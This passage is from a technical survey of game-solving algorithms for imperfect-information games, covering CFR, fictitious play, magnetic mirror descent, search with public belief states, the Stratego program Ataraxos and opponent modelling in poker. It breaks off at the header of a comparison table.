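CFR also guarantees that, after *T* iterations, a player's average regret is at most the range of payoffs, times the number of the player's information sets, times the square root of the number of actions, divided by √*T*. For Kuhn poker this is 4 × 6 × √2 ÷ √*T*, so guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 of a chip takes about 11.5 million iterations. CFR usually converges much faster than the bound implies. Zinkevich and colleagues applied a version of CFR that samples the cards to two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. They first grouped similar card sequences, which shrank the game from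 about 10<sup>18</sup> states to 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>. After 200 million iterations the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet its policy was exploitable by less than 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand. After 2 billion iterations this fell to 2.2 thousandths, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. The exploitability figures assume an opponent who groups the cards in the same way. An opponent who distinguishes hands that the program treats as identical could win more.

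### Fictitious play and double oracle

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, also relies on an average. In every round, each player makes the best response to how often the opponent has played each action so far. These frequencies approach equilibrium even though the actions keep changing. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players open with rock, both switch to paper for a few rounds, until scissors does better against the record, and then switch to scissors. They keep cycling through the three actions in longer and longer runs.

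Julia Robinson proved that the method converges in every two-player zero-sum game, but it can be very slow. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* rounds. Wang refuted this with a counterexample in 2025, and Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no fixed power of *t* gives a rate that holds for all games. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as *t*<sup>−1/*k*</sup>. When *k* = 4, each player has 20 actions, and cutting the gap to a tenth of its size takes 10,000 times as many rounds. They developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini and formalized it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proof.

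The double oracle algorithm keeps a short list of policies for each player. It solves the small game in which players may choose only from these lists, instead of averaging over a long history, and then adds each player's best response from the full game. It repeats these steps until the best responses no longer gain anything. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, it adds paper, then scissors, and then finds the equilibrium.

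Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that the algorithm often needs only tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games too large to enumerate. They also found games where it needs far more. In one, both players name a number, and the higher number wins one point, or two if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both name the highest number allowed. But the best reply to a list that ends at 5 is 6, so the algorithm moves up one number at a time. If players enter the number as *k* binary digits, the description of the game grows only in proportion to *k*, while the number of iterations grows like 2<sup>*k*</sup>.

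### Magnetic mirror descent

CFR, fictitious play and double oracle all return a mixture of many policies. This is awkward for neural networks, because training normally produces one current network and the program would have to store or imitate all the earlier ones. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied magnetic mirror descent, a method in which the current policy itself converges. Its update is

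π<sub>*t*+1</sub> = argmax<sub>π</sub> [ E<sub>*A*∼π</sub> *q*<sub>*t*</sub>(*A*) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π<sub>*t*</sub>) ]

The first term is the average value of the actions that the new policy π would choose, where *q*<sub>*t*</sub>(*A*) is the value of action *A* at step *t*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term penalizes distance from a fixed reference policy ρ, called the magnet, which is often uniform. The third penalizes distance from the current policy and so limits the size of the step. The numbers α and η set the strength of the pull and the step size. With a finite list of actions, the solution is

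π<sub>*t*+1</sub> ∝ [ π<sub>*t*</sub> × ρ<sup>αη</sup> × exp(η*q*<sub>*t*</sub>) ]<sup>1/(1+αη)</sup>

In the earlier example, player 2 holds a queen and faces a bet from a player 1 who acts uniformly at random. Calling is worth 0 on average and folding −1. With a uniform magnet, α = 1/4 and η = 1, one update raises the probability of calling from 50% to 69%, whereas CFR raises it to 100%. If player 1 never changed, further updates would raise it to only about 98%, because the magnet keeps pulling it back toward 50%.

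That pull stops the cycling. Without it, a common version of the update reduces to both players taking ordinary gradient steps, which cycle or diverge at any step size. Sokota and colleagues proved that, with the pull and small enough steps, the policies approach a single point exponentially fast in one-shot games. They proved the same for sequential games when the update acts on whole sequences of actions, but had only experimental evidence for the more convenient version that updates each information set separately. Kalogiannis and Farina later proved in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2025) that several related policy gradient methods reach an approximate equilibrium in sequential games without averaging.

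Magnetic mirror descent approaches a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still sometimes choose worse ones. This coincides with the Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors with a uniform magnet, but not in most games. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that some exploitability therefore remains if the magnet and its strength stay fixed. They prefer R-NaD, a related method that subtracts the penalty from the payoffs and periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Each replacement defines a new problem, and the solutions of these problems converge to a Nash equilibrium.

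### A large comparison of deep-learning methods

Standard policy gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) also combine value, regularization and limited steps, but they were developed for single-agent problems. Many researchers had dismissed them as unsound for games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that they only needed better tuning, in particular a stronger push towards randomness than is usual with one agent.

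To test this, they wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games with about 6 to 27 million information sets each. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They compared PPO, a variant called PPG and magnetic mirror descent with four specialized methods, NFSP (based on fictitious play), PSRO (based on double oracle), ESCHER (based on CFR) and R-NaD. For each method in each game, they tried 50 randomly chosen settings with three runs per setting, then ran the five best settings ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs.

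None of the specialized methods beat the generic ones. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases, PSRO matched them only sporadically, and ESCHER was never competitive. Magnetic mirror descent averaged +0.30 against NFSP, +0.30 against ESCHER and +0.40 against PSRO in direct play in one version of hidden tic-tac-toe (a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1).

This is good evidence that a simple method should be tried first, but the comparison has limits. The team that expected this result also tuned the methods, though it published its code and all its runs. Four of the five games are very similar, and only one method from each family was tested, although dozens of PSRO variants exist. Every run also stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability was apparently still falling.

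The result is also weak evidence about CFR in its original, tabular form, which stores a separate entry for every information set. ESCHER replaces that table with neural networks trained on sampled games, and this approximation may explain its poor results. Rudolph and colleagues used a tabular variant, discounted CFR, to compute the near-equilibrium policies for their direct matches. They also did not test search, which the strongest poker and Stratego programs use during play. All seven methods choose each move directly from a trained policy.

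### Algorithms that language models discovered

Researchers have refined CFR by hand for years, such as by giving early iterations less weight. Li, Schultz and colleagues automated this work in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a collection of programs and has a language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite the promising ones. Gemini edited the code that accumulates regrets, turns them into a policy and averages the policies, and AlphaEvolve scored each new version by its exploitability on four small games.

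The best version, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games after 1,000 iterations, in a comparison with seven human-designed variants. It was also complicated, so the team removed its parts one at a time. Three of them mattered on the 14 games outside the training set:

- The algorithm leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. Without this delay, exploitability rose about a hundredfold.
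- It discards negative regret quickly. At iteration 100 it keeps 99.9% of an action's total if the total is positive but only 39% if it is negative, so an action that did badly early on can soon return.
- It counts the latest regret a second time when choosing the next policy, as a forecast of what will happen next.

A simplified version with only these parts, WOP-CFR, was about six times as exploitable as VAD-CFR on the training games but about a quarter less exploitable on the others. The language model had apparently fitted some of its code to the training games. Applying the same process to PSRO produced SHOR-PSRO and a simplified version, PM-PSRO, each of which did best on 12 of the 18 games. The results come from a single evolutionary run and from games with fewer than 350,000 information sets, and the new algorithms lack the original CFR's convergence proof.

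Language models can also work inside the loop by writing each best response as a readable program, as in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026). The resulting mixture of programs had competitive exploitability in a many-hand version of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. Writing programs takes far fewer model calls than asking a model for every move, which took 1,000 calls per game. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) evolved search algorithms meant for any game and tested them in more than 400 environments. The algorithm they studied most closely ranked first in all four groups of tests. But the rankings came from matches against other programs, which don't show how much a worst-case opponent could win.

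### Where the guarantee ends

An equilibrium ensures only that no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this also protects the agent, because the opponent can lower the agent's payoff only by raising its own. An equilibrium does not guarantee this protection when there are more than two players or when payoffs are not exactly opposed.

In a game with three players, each secretly chooses heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. If all three choose at random, everyone averages zero and nobody can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them switch to always choosing heads, an agent that keeps choosing at random differs from them half the time and loses one chip per round on average. The two need not communicate, since each can make the switch independently.

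The same game shows why several equilibria cause trouble. All three players choosing heads is also an equilibrium, as is all three choosing tails. An agent that always chooses heads against two players who always choose tails loses two chips every round, although each is following some equilibrium. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium policy of one player is optimal against any equilibrium policy of the other. For example, player 1 in Kuhn poker can choose any allowed value of *a* without consulting player 2.

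Exploitability scores need careful interpretation for the same reason. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Li and colleagues use several test games with three or four players and define exploitability as the average gain from one player's change of policy. An agent with a score of zero could still be exploited by two opponents who both change policy. Regret minimization has contributed to superhuman poker programs for more than two players, but that success was shown by experiment and does not follow from the theorem.

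The guarantee can fail even with two players if their interests only partly conflict. In an example from Neller and Lanctot, Monica prefers a film and Gary a football game, but each would rather go together than alone. Going together is worth 2 to the one who prefers that event and 1 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing to either. Both going to the film is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the game. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite two times in three, but they end up apart so often that each averages only 2/3. If Monica follows the equilibrium she likes best and Gary follows his, both get nothing. They could average 1.5 each by letting a coin toss they both see decide where they go, but they would have to agree to this first.

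Finding an equilibrium is also harder in such games. Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games efficiently once their payoffs are in a table. For general payoffs, finding an exact equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, which is strong evidence that no efficient method exists. Fictitious play may never converge, and the proof that CFR's average policies approach equilibrium no longer applies. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) presents an efficient algorithm, found using OpenAI's Codex, with the best guarantee so far for two players. Under the strategies it finds, a player might still gain almost 31% of the full range of payoffs by switching to another policy.

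## Searching ahead when the position is only partly known

The methods described so far produce a complete policy before play begins. A chess program also computes during play. It follows possible continuations from the current position, estimates the value of each position where it stops, and works back to the move with the best result. This improves a rough policy for the current position. The same procedure fails in games with hidden information, because positions in those games have no fixed value.

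In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) show how chess-style search can fail when information is hidden, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose player 1 chooses first and player 2 then chooses without seeing that choice. A chess-style program playing as player 1 would look one move ahead and assign each resulting position its equilibrium value. All three values are zero; rock, for example, loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two points from scissors 20% of the time. The search therefore gives the program no basis for choosing the equilibrium mixture over playing rock every time. But if it always played rock, player 2 could always play paper,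 and rock would be worth −1.

The value of an action depends on how often the player chooses it. In Kuhn poker, it also depends on what the player does with other cards. Betting with a jack can succeed only because player 1 also bets with kings, which gives player 2 a reason to fold a queen.

### Playing as if the hidden cards were known

One shortcut is to guess the hidden cards many times, solve each imagined deal as if all the cards were face up, and choose the action with the best average result. A program that does this never bluffs in Kuhn poker. When it holds a jack, player 2 can see the jack in every imagined deal and always calls a bet, so betting loses two chips and checking loses only one.

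The program also overestimates the value of a queen. If player 2 has the jack, the program calculates that both players will check and it will win one chip. If player 2 has the king, the program calculates that it will fold to a bet and lose one chip. The average is zero, but at the equilibrium a queen loses a third of a chip, because player 1 doesn't know which bets to call. More guesses don't help, since the program makes the same mistake in each one.

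For the same reason, such a program assigns no value to information. In the game with the hidden pet, it would assume that Bob already knew whether the pet was a cat or a dog, so Alice would never give up 5 points to show him.

### Public belief states

A sound search needs a richer description of the position. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the card that player holds. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update both players' ranges, meaning the probabilities that they hold each card. The two versions are strategically identical if the players' policies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone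 knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The modified game has no private information, so its positions have definite values. Each position, called a public belief state, consists of the public record and the probabilities of the players' possible private hands. In this game it contains 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and a single "move" consists of 156 probabilities. In Kuhn's equilibrium with *a* = 1/3, the public belief state after an opening bet gives player 1 a jack with probability 1/4 and a king with probability 3/4. Player 2 has a jack with probability 3/8, a queen with probability 1/2 and a king with probability only 1/8, since player 1 probably holds the king. A real opponent doesn't announce a policy, so a program usually has to calculate these numbers from its own estimate of equilibrium play.

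### Solving the rest of the game

A subgame is the part of a game that follows from a public belief state, and a program can run CFR on it during play. But solving a subgame in isolation is unsafe, because the solution may be to fold every queen to a bet, which player 1 can exploit.

One remedy is to record what the opponent could have earned with each hand by not entering the subgame. At the equilibrium, checking is worth −1 to player 1 with a jack and 7/6 with a king. If player 2 calls with a queen with probability *c* and plays other cards correctly, betting earns player 1 (−1 − 3*c*)/2 with a jack and 1 + *c*/2 with a king. Checking is at least as good as betting with a jack only if *c* is at least 1/3, and with a king only if *c* is at most 1/3, so both conditions hold only at the equilibrium rate of 1/3.

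*DeepStack* (2017) used this kind of search to reach expert level in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets. It re-solved the game at every decision, used the new strategy for one action and then discarded it. A neural network estimated values at the point where the search stopped. DeepStack trained this network on randomly generated public belief states. Brown and colleagues compare this training to learning Go from randomly placed stones.

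Libratus also solved subgames during play. It beat four leading poker players in 2017, and Pluribus later won at six-player tables, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) reports. Pluribus did not use a value network for belief states. At the point where its search stopped looking ahead, each simulated player could choose among several precomputed policies for the rest of the hand, so a plan had to work against more than one continuation.

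ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches during training as well as in play. It solves a short subgame, trains its value network on the result, moves to a public belief state at the end of that subgame and repeats. It provably approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and it beat a top professional at two-player no-limit hold'em by a statistically significant margin.

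### When there are too many hands to list

All these poker programs depend on being able to list every possible private hand. Hold'em has only 1,326 private hands and about 1.6 million combinations of both players' hands. Stratego has more than 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements, so a computer recording a billion probabilities per second would need more than 10<sup>16</sup> years to write out a single range.

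Fog-of-war chess poses a similar problem. Players see only their own pieces and the squares to which they can legally move, and they win by capturing the king. A player often has a million possible positions to consider, and the number can reach a billion. The earlier search methods also need every position that the opponent might consider possible, every position that the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on. Even in Kuhn poker, which has only one queen, a player holding it has to consider deals in which the opponent has the queen, because an opponent with the jack might think that the player has the king, and a player with the king might think that the opponent has the queen.

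Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that in fog-of-war chess this process can lead to 10<sup>18</sup> positions. They show two positions, each two moves into the game, that look unrelated but are connected by at least nine levels of "I think that you think". They designed their program, Obscuro, on the assumption that the higher levels hardly matter. It essentially considers only positions that the opponent might, given what Obscuro has observed, believe to be the true one.

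On each move, Obscuro draws at most a few hundred positions from the full list of those that fit its observations. It combines them with the still-relevant part of its previous search. Until time runs out, it runs a fast variant of CFR on the resulting game while extending the lines of play that the current strategies make likely. It then mixes among at most three moves. With this limit, the full program scored 70% against a version that could mix more freely.

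Obscuro scored 85% against the best earlier program in 1,000 games, and it beat the top-ranked human 16–4 while running on ordinary consumer hardware. The human match gave each player about three minutes, the usual pace for the game. The match does not establish that Obscuro is hard to exploit, and the method has no general guarantee, because the positions it leaves out of its search can matter. Obscuro also takes its position values from Stockfish, a chess engine that assumes both players can see the whole board. This brings back some of the error of treating hidden information as visible, though only at the end of each line of play. Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning an evaluation suited to hidden information instead.

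### Ataraxos

Obscuro still keeps a complete list of possible positions for its own side. That would be impossible in Stratego, where Ataraxos works from samples alone. Ataraxos first learns from scratch through self-play, using one network to arrange its 40 pieces and another to choose moves and predict the result. Its updates balance reward against a pull towards randomness, as in magnetic mirror descent. Both the pull and the size of the updates start large and shrink during training. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too quickly gave rapid early gains, but then the policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit. Weakening it too slowly left the program's play underdeveloped.

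The belief network described earlier then trains on games played by the finished policy. During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move in four steps:

1. The belief network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements, with the move network choosing for both sides. In its main match it used 1,000 playouts, each up to 40 moves deep, counting both players' moves.
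3. It averages the network's predictions at the positions reached, which gives a value for each candidate.
4. It uses these values to make one more update to its policy, for the current decision only, and draws its move from the updated policy.

This avoids the open-card error because the move network uses only what the side to move would know. The last step matters just as much because it limits how far a chance difference in the playouts can shift the program's play. Suppose a program in Kuhn poker calls with a queen one time in three, and its playouts happen to give values of −0.9 for calling and −1 for folding. A program that always chose the higher-valued action would now call every time. With a step size of 1 and no pull towards randomness, the update raises the calling rate only from 33% to 36%.

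Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of penalizing search for departing from the network's policy, using Elo, the rating scale from chess. The move network alone rated 2095, and search with the penalty raised this to 2218, an expected score of about 67% against the network alone. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1733, because the search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share. Replacing the belief network with beliefs based on a random opponent gave 2148, so good beliefs accounted for more than half of the gain from search.

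*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) helps explain why the search can be so simple. It proves that a program can compute certain equilibria with a built-in pull towards randomness as if the game had perfect information. It also proves that these equilibria can be as close to a Nash equilibrium as desired. The pull breaks ties, such as the one between calling and folding a queen, that a program could otherwise settle in an exploitable way.

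### The match against Niemeijer, and DeepNash

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more Dutch and online titles than anyone else. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The games took three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. He earned $100 for each win. These conditions make the result stronger evidence than a short match against an unprepared opponent, though 20 games against one person cannot rule out a weakness he failed to find. At the world championship that August, attendees played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

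DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, used neither search nor an explicit belief about the opponent's pieces, because DeepMind (2022) considered game-tree search "not sufficiently scalable" for Stratego. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained a network with R-NaD and filtered out improbable moves and obvious mistakes during play. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place there.

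Sokota and colleagues argue that this overstates DeepNash's strength, because most strong players had already left Gravon and the opponents did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including one to Niemeijer. These criticisms come from a rival team, but the championship record supports them. DeepMind told the team that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs have never played each other.

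Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Faster software explains part of this difference, but Ataraxos also learned from fewer games, about 163 million compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

### Other games

The same design worked in three other games. In Barrage Stratego, which gives each player 8 pieces instead of 40, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three top players, each a two-time world champion. It played three of these series without search, because the belief network was not ready. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, it beat the strongest earlier programs.

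It set records in Hanabi with two to five players. Its two-player teams averaged 24.65 points out of 25 and achieved a perfect score in 78% of games, using about a hundredth of the computation of the previous best method. But all the players were copies of the same program, so these scores don't show how well it would play with unfamiliar partners.

The table compares the trained network alone with the full program.

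| Test | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego, Elo rating | 2095 | 2218 |
| Barrage Stratego against Niemeijer (wins–losses–draws) | 26–21–3 | 31–14–5 |
| Dou dizhu against PerfectDou, average score | 0.152 | 0.199 |

The Barrage comparison is the weakest of these, because luck can strongly affect a result over only 50 games. Niemeijer also played these games second, after learning something about the program's style.

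### When search is worth its cost

The trained networks were already strong in all three tests, and an agent for another game, Generals.io, relies on training alone. In this game, two players expand their territory on a grid, see only the squares next to their own, and try to capture each other's base. Both move at the same time, every half second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, first released in June 2026) describes an agent trained with PPO against its current self. Training used no human games, no pool of past opponents and no search, and the agent was rewarded only for winning. Early training games started with the bases a few squares apart, because an untrained agent would almost never find a distant one.

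After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. It also beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The agent has no separate belief network, but one part of its single network appears to track the opponent's hidden base. After first contact with the enemy, while the base was still out of sight, that part focused most strongly on the correct block of nine squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues did not test whether the agent's decisions depend on this signal.

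The agent shows that superhuman play under imperfect information doesn't require search. But nobody has tested it with search added, so search might still help in this game. Time is one obstacle. The agent plays on a laptop processor with half a second per move, whereas Ataraxos's full search takes about 1.26 seconds on a data-centre GPU, roughly 300 times as long as using the network alone. A lighter search that took about a fifth as long as the full search still delivered 60% of the Elo gain.

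The returns also diminish as search gets longer. When Zhang and Sandholm doubled Obscuro's time per move from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second, it scored 56.4% against the version with less time. Doubling from 8 to 16 seconds gave only 52.3%. Search seems most valuable when exact tactics matter, there is time to calculate, and a usable evaluation already exists. Obscuro needed no self-play training, and even with a crude evaluation that counted only pieces and visible squares, it scored 55% against the previous best program.

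Both search and self-play need a fast simulator that reproduces the game accurately. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion simulated steps. Generating them would take about six hours at 10 million steps per second, the speed its simulator was designed to reach. At one step per second, which might be realistic if each step needed a reply from a large language model, it would take 6,600 years. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 real games and found that it matched the official game on every square at every turn. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) suggests business negotiations and cybersecurity as possible applications of Ataraxos. But a negotiation has no complete rulebook to simulate, and errors in the simulated counterpart's behaviour would carry over into both the trained policy and the search.

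## Modelling a particular opponent and using its mistakes

Ataraxos did not adapt to Niemeijer during their match. To win more from a weak player than equilibrium play does, an agent needs an opponent model, which is an estimate of how that particular opponent acts, and a policy that uses it. The model is never exactly right, so the agent also has to limit how much it can lose when the model is wrong.

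### Learning how often an opponent bluffs

Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker wants to estimate how often player 1 bets with a jack. A common way to represent the estimate is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of earlier observations. Starting with Beta(1, 2) is like having seen player 1 bet one jack and check two. Its mean is 1/3, the highest bluffing rate that an equilibrium allows. Player 2 then sees player 1 bet seven jacks and check two. Adding these counts gives Beta(8, 4), which has a mean of 8/12, or 2/3.

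If player 1 also bets every king, then at this bluffing rate calling with a queen is worth 0.6 of a chip more on average than folding, as in the earlier example. Player 2 should therefore always call with a queen. Calling is better whenever the true bluffing rate is above 1/3, which has a 99% probability under Beta(8, 4).

If player 1 then stops bluffing, every bet comes from a king, and each call loses one chip more than folding. Compared with equilibrium play, which calls with one queen in three, always calling gains 1/9 of a chip per hand while player 1 bluffs with two jacks in three, but loses 1/9 once the bluffs stop. No opponent can make that loss larger, so the policy's exploitability is also 1/9 of a chip per hand.

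### What different models assume, and how much data they need

Albrecht and Stone sort methods for modelling other agents into seven families and compare their assumptions. Some methods infer plans, goals or nested beliefs, while simpler ones predict actions from past behaviour or match the agent to a known type. Some assume that an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, which is wrong for a player who bluffs with a jack only some of the time. The count of jacks assumes that player 1's bluffing rate depends only on the card and doesn't change over time. If player 1 bluffs mostly after losing a hand, the estimate of 2/3 is too low after a loss and too high otherwise.

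Counting requires a separate estimate for each situation, so it needs much more data in larger games. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) tested counting in Kuhn poker, with the learner as player 1 and opponents whose policies had only two unknown numbers. The learned response took about 200 hands to come close to the maximum gain against one opponent, and generally several hundred against the others. But learning for 50 hands and then exploiting the result worked well in matches of up to 400 hands. A bad prior did much more harm when it was weighted as 20 imaginary observations than when it was weighted as two.

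The learner's own play also affected how fast it learned. All of player 1's equilibrium policies are equally safe, but Hoehn and colleagues found that those with *a* above about 0.23 typically led to faster learning. These policies bet and call more often, so the learner sees more of the opponent's choices.

Modelling an opponent by counting its actions becomes impractical against a human in Texas hold'em because it takes too many hands. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) typically used 5 million observed hands to model a poker program this way, and needed about 1 million for a reasonable model, even after grouping similar hands together. Ordinary play also reaches too few of the possible situations, so they had the program play against an opponent that called and raised at random.

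An agent needs far fewer observations if it chooses from a fixed list of types, each with a complete policy. Suppose the list contains one type that bluffs with a third of jacks and another that bluffs with two-thirds, and player 2 considers them equally likely. Each jack that player 1 bets doubles the odds in favour of the second type, and each jack that player 1 checks halves them. After seven bets and two checks, the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. But the method assumes that the true policy is on the list or close to something on it. If player 1 actually bluffs with half of all jacks, the odds drift up and down at random, and after 100 jacks player 2 will more often than not be over 97% certain of one of the two wrong types.

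In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) built such a list for Leduc hold'em by drawing 1,000 policies at random from a broad prior. Within 20 hands, one policy usually had nearly all the posterior probability. They compared three ways to use the posterior: a best response to the whole distribution, to the most probable policy, or to a policy sampled from the distribution (Thompson sampling). Over 200 hands, all three won more than an older count-based program against opponents drawn from the same prior, which Southey and colleagues acknowledge is the most favourable test for the method. In Texas hold'em, Thompson sampling had only a small advantage over the count-based program.

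### Networks that adapt from the record of play

A third approach does most of the learning before the match. A neural network trains against many opponents, then adapts to a new one during play by using the record of earlier hands, without changing its weights. StratFormer, by Caen and colleagues, works this way in Leduc hold'em. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and its context can hold about 375 hands. Its input includes how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. One output predicts the opponent's next action, and another chooses StratFormer's own.

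The training opponents were 50 distorted versions of an equilibrium policy. The network first learned to predict their actions while the agent used equilibrium play. It then learned to imitate a mixture of equilibrium play and the exact best response to each opponent, with more weight on the best response for more exploitable opponents.

Against 12 new opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play (the big blind is a standard betting unit in poker). Most of this came from one extremely aggressive opponent, against which it gained 0.821, and the average gain over the other 11 was 0.041. It did 0.050 worse per hand than equilibrium play against an opponent that played the equilibrium itself, and 0.171 worse against one that called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against the second of these, which rarely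 folded. If so, the problem may be more in how StratFormer responded than in how it predicted the opponent's play. The same procedure generated the test and training opponents, so the experiment provides little evidence about how StratFormer would do against opponents with other kinds of weakness.

Related systems try to prepare for less familiar opponents. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Jing and colleagues that simulates opponents' policies to adapt to unfamiliar behaviour. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes OEOM, which keeps generating new training opponents and uses reinforcement learning to train a network that adapts in context. The paper's own system has a language model write out the opponent's decision process as a graph. However, Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, considers the effectiveness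 of opponent modelling in such games "quite limited" so far.

### Bluffs that nobody sees

The count of nine jacks depended on player 2 being able to see them. In practice, the hand ends when player 2 folds, so a successful bluff stays hidden and the evidence is what statisticians call censored.

Suppose player 2 receives a queen 180 times. Player 1 has a king in 90 of these hands and always bets it. In the other 90, player 1 has a jack, which it bets 60 times and checks 30 times. Player 2 checks after a check, so all 30 checked jacks are shown. If player 2 calls one bet in three, only about 20 of the 60 bluffs are shown. Player 2 would then estimate from the visible jacks that player 1 bluffs with 20 out of 50, or 40%, when the true rate is 67%. If player 2 always folds a queen to a bet, the estimate is zero, which appears to justify folding. Hands in which player 2 holds a king tend to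 make the estimate too high, because player 1 can check a jack and then fold it unseen.

Southey and colleagues correct for this by calculating the probability of everything player 2 did see, summed over all the cards the opponent could have held. If *b* is the bluffing rate, a bet followed by a fold has a probability of (1 + *b*)/2, because player 1 is equally likely to have a king or a jack, always bets the king, and bets the jack with probability *b*. A check with a jack has a probability of (1 − *b*)/2. Even if player 2 folds every queen, 150 bets and 30 checked jacks are most probable when *b* is 2/3. Player 1 would have had a jack in about 90 of these 180 hands, so the 60 jacks that player 2 never saw must be among the bets.

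The sum makes the posterior more complicated than a Beta distribution. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) presents an exact algorithm for Dirichlet priors, which extend Beta priors to more than two actions. It leaves open the case where the agent only sometimes sees the opponent's cards.

A wrong model can also stop the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Southey and colleagues observed this in the count-based program, which could come to predict that its opponent always had the winning hand. It then folded so often that it never got evidence against that prediction. A prior makes such extreme predictions less likely. Thompson sampling adds some protection because it occasionally samples an opponent policy that bluffs, which leads the agent to call.

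### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

Johanson and colleagues showed that a best response to one opponent can lose to another, even a weak one. The program A60 was so weak that the best response to a model of it won 2.17 small bets per hand, yet the best responses to six other programs all lost to it. An approximate equilibrium policy beat A60.

Johanson and colleagues' remedy, the restricted Nash response, is an equilibrium of a modified game. At the start of each hand, a random draw that the player cannot see determines whether the opponent must follow the model, with probability *p*, or may play freely. When *p* is 0, the solution is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and when *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model. They proved that, for any *p* above 0, no policy of equal or lower exploitability wins more against the model than the restricted Nash response does.

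In the Kuhn example, always calling with a queen gains 1/9 of a chip if player 1 follows the model and loses up to 1/9 if player 1 plays freely. The restricted Nash response therefore calls with one queen in three when *p* is below 1/2 and with every queen when *p* is above 1/2. A larger game contains many such decisions, which can switch at different values of *p*, so the policy changes more gradually as *p* increases.

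The table compares the two kinds of response in Texas hold'em. The restricted responses use a value of *p* chosen to make their exploitability close to 100. All figures are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and the averages cover the same eight opponents.

| Program modelled | Best response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average |
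|---|---|---|---|---|
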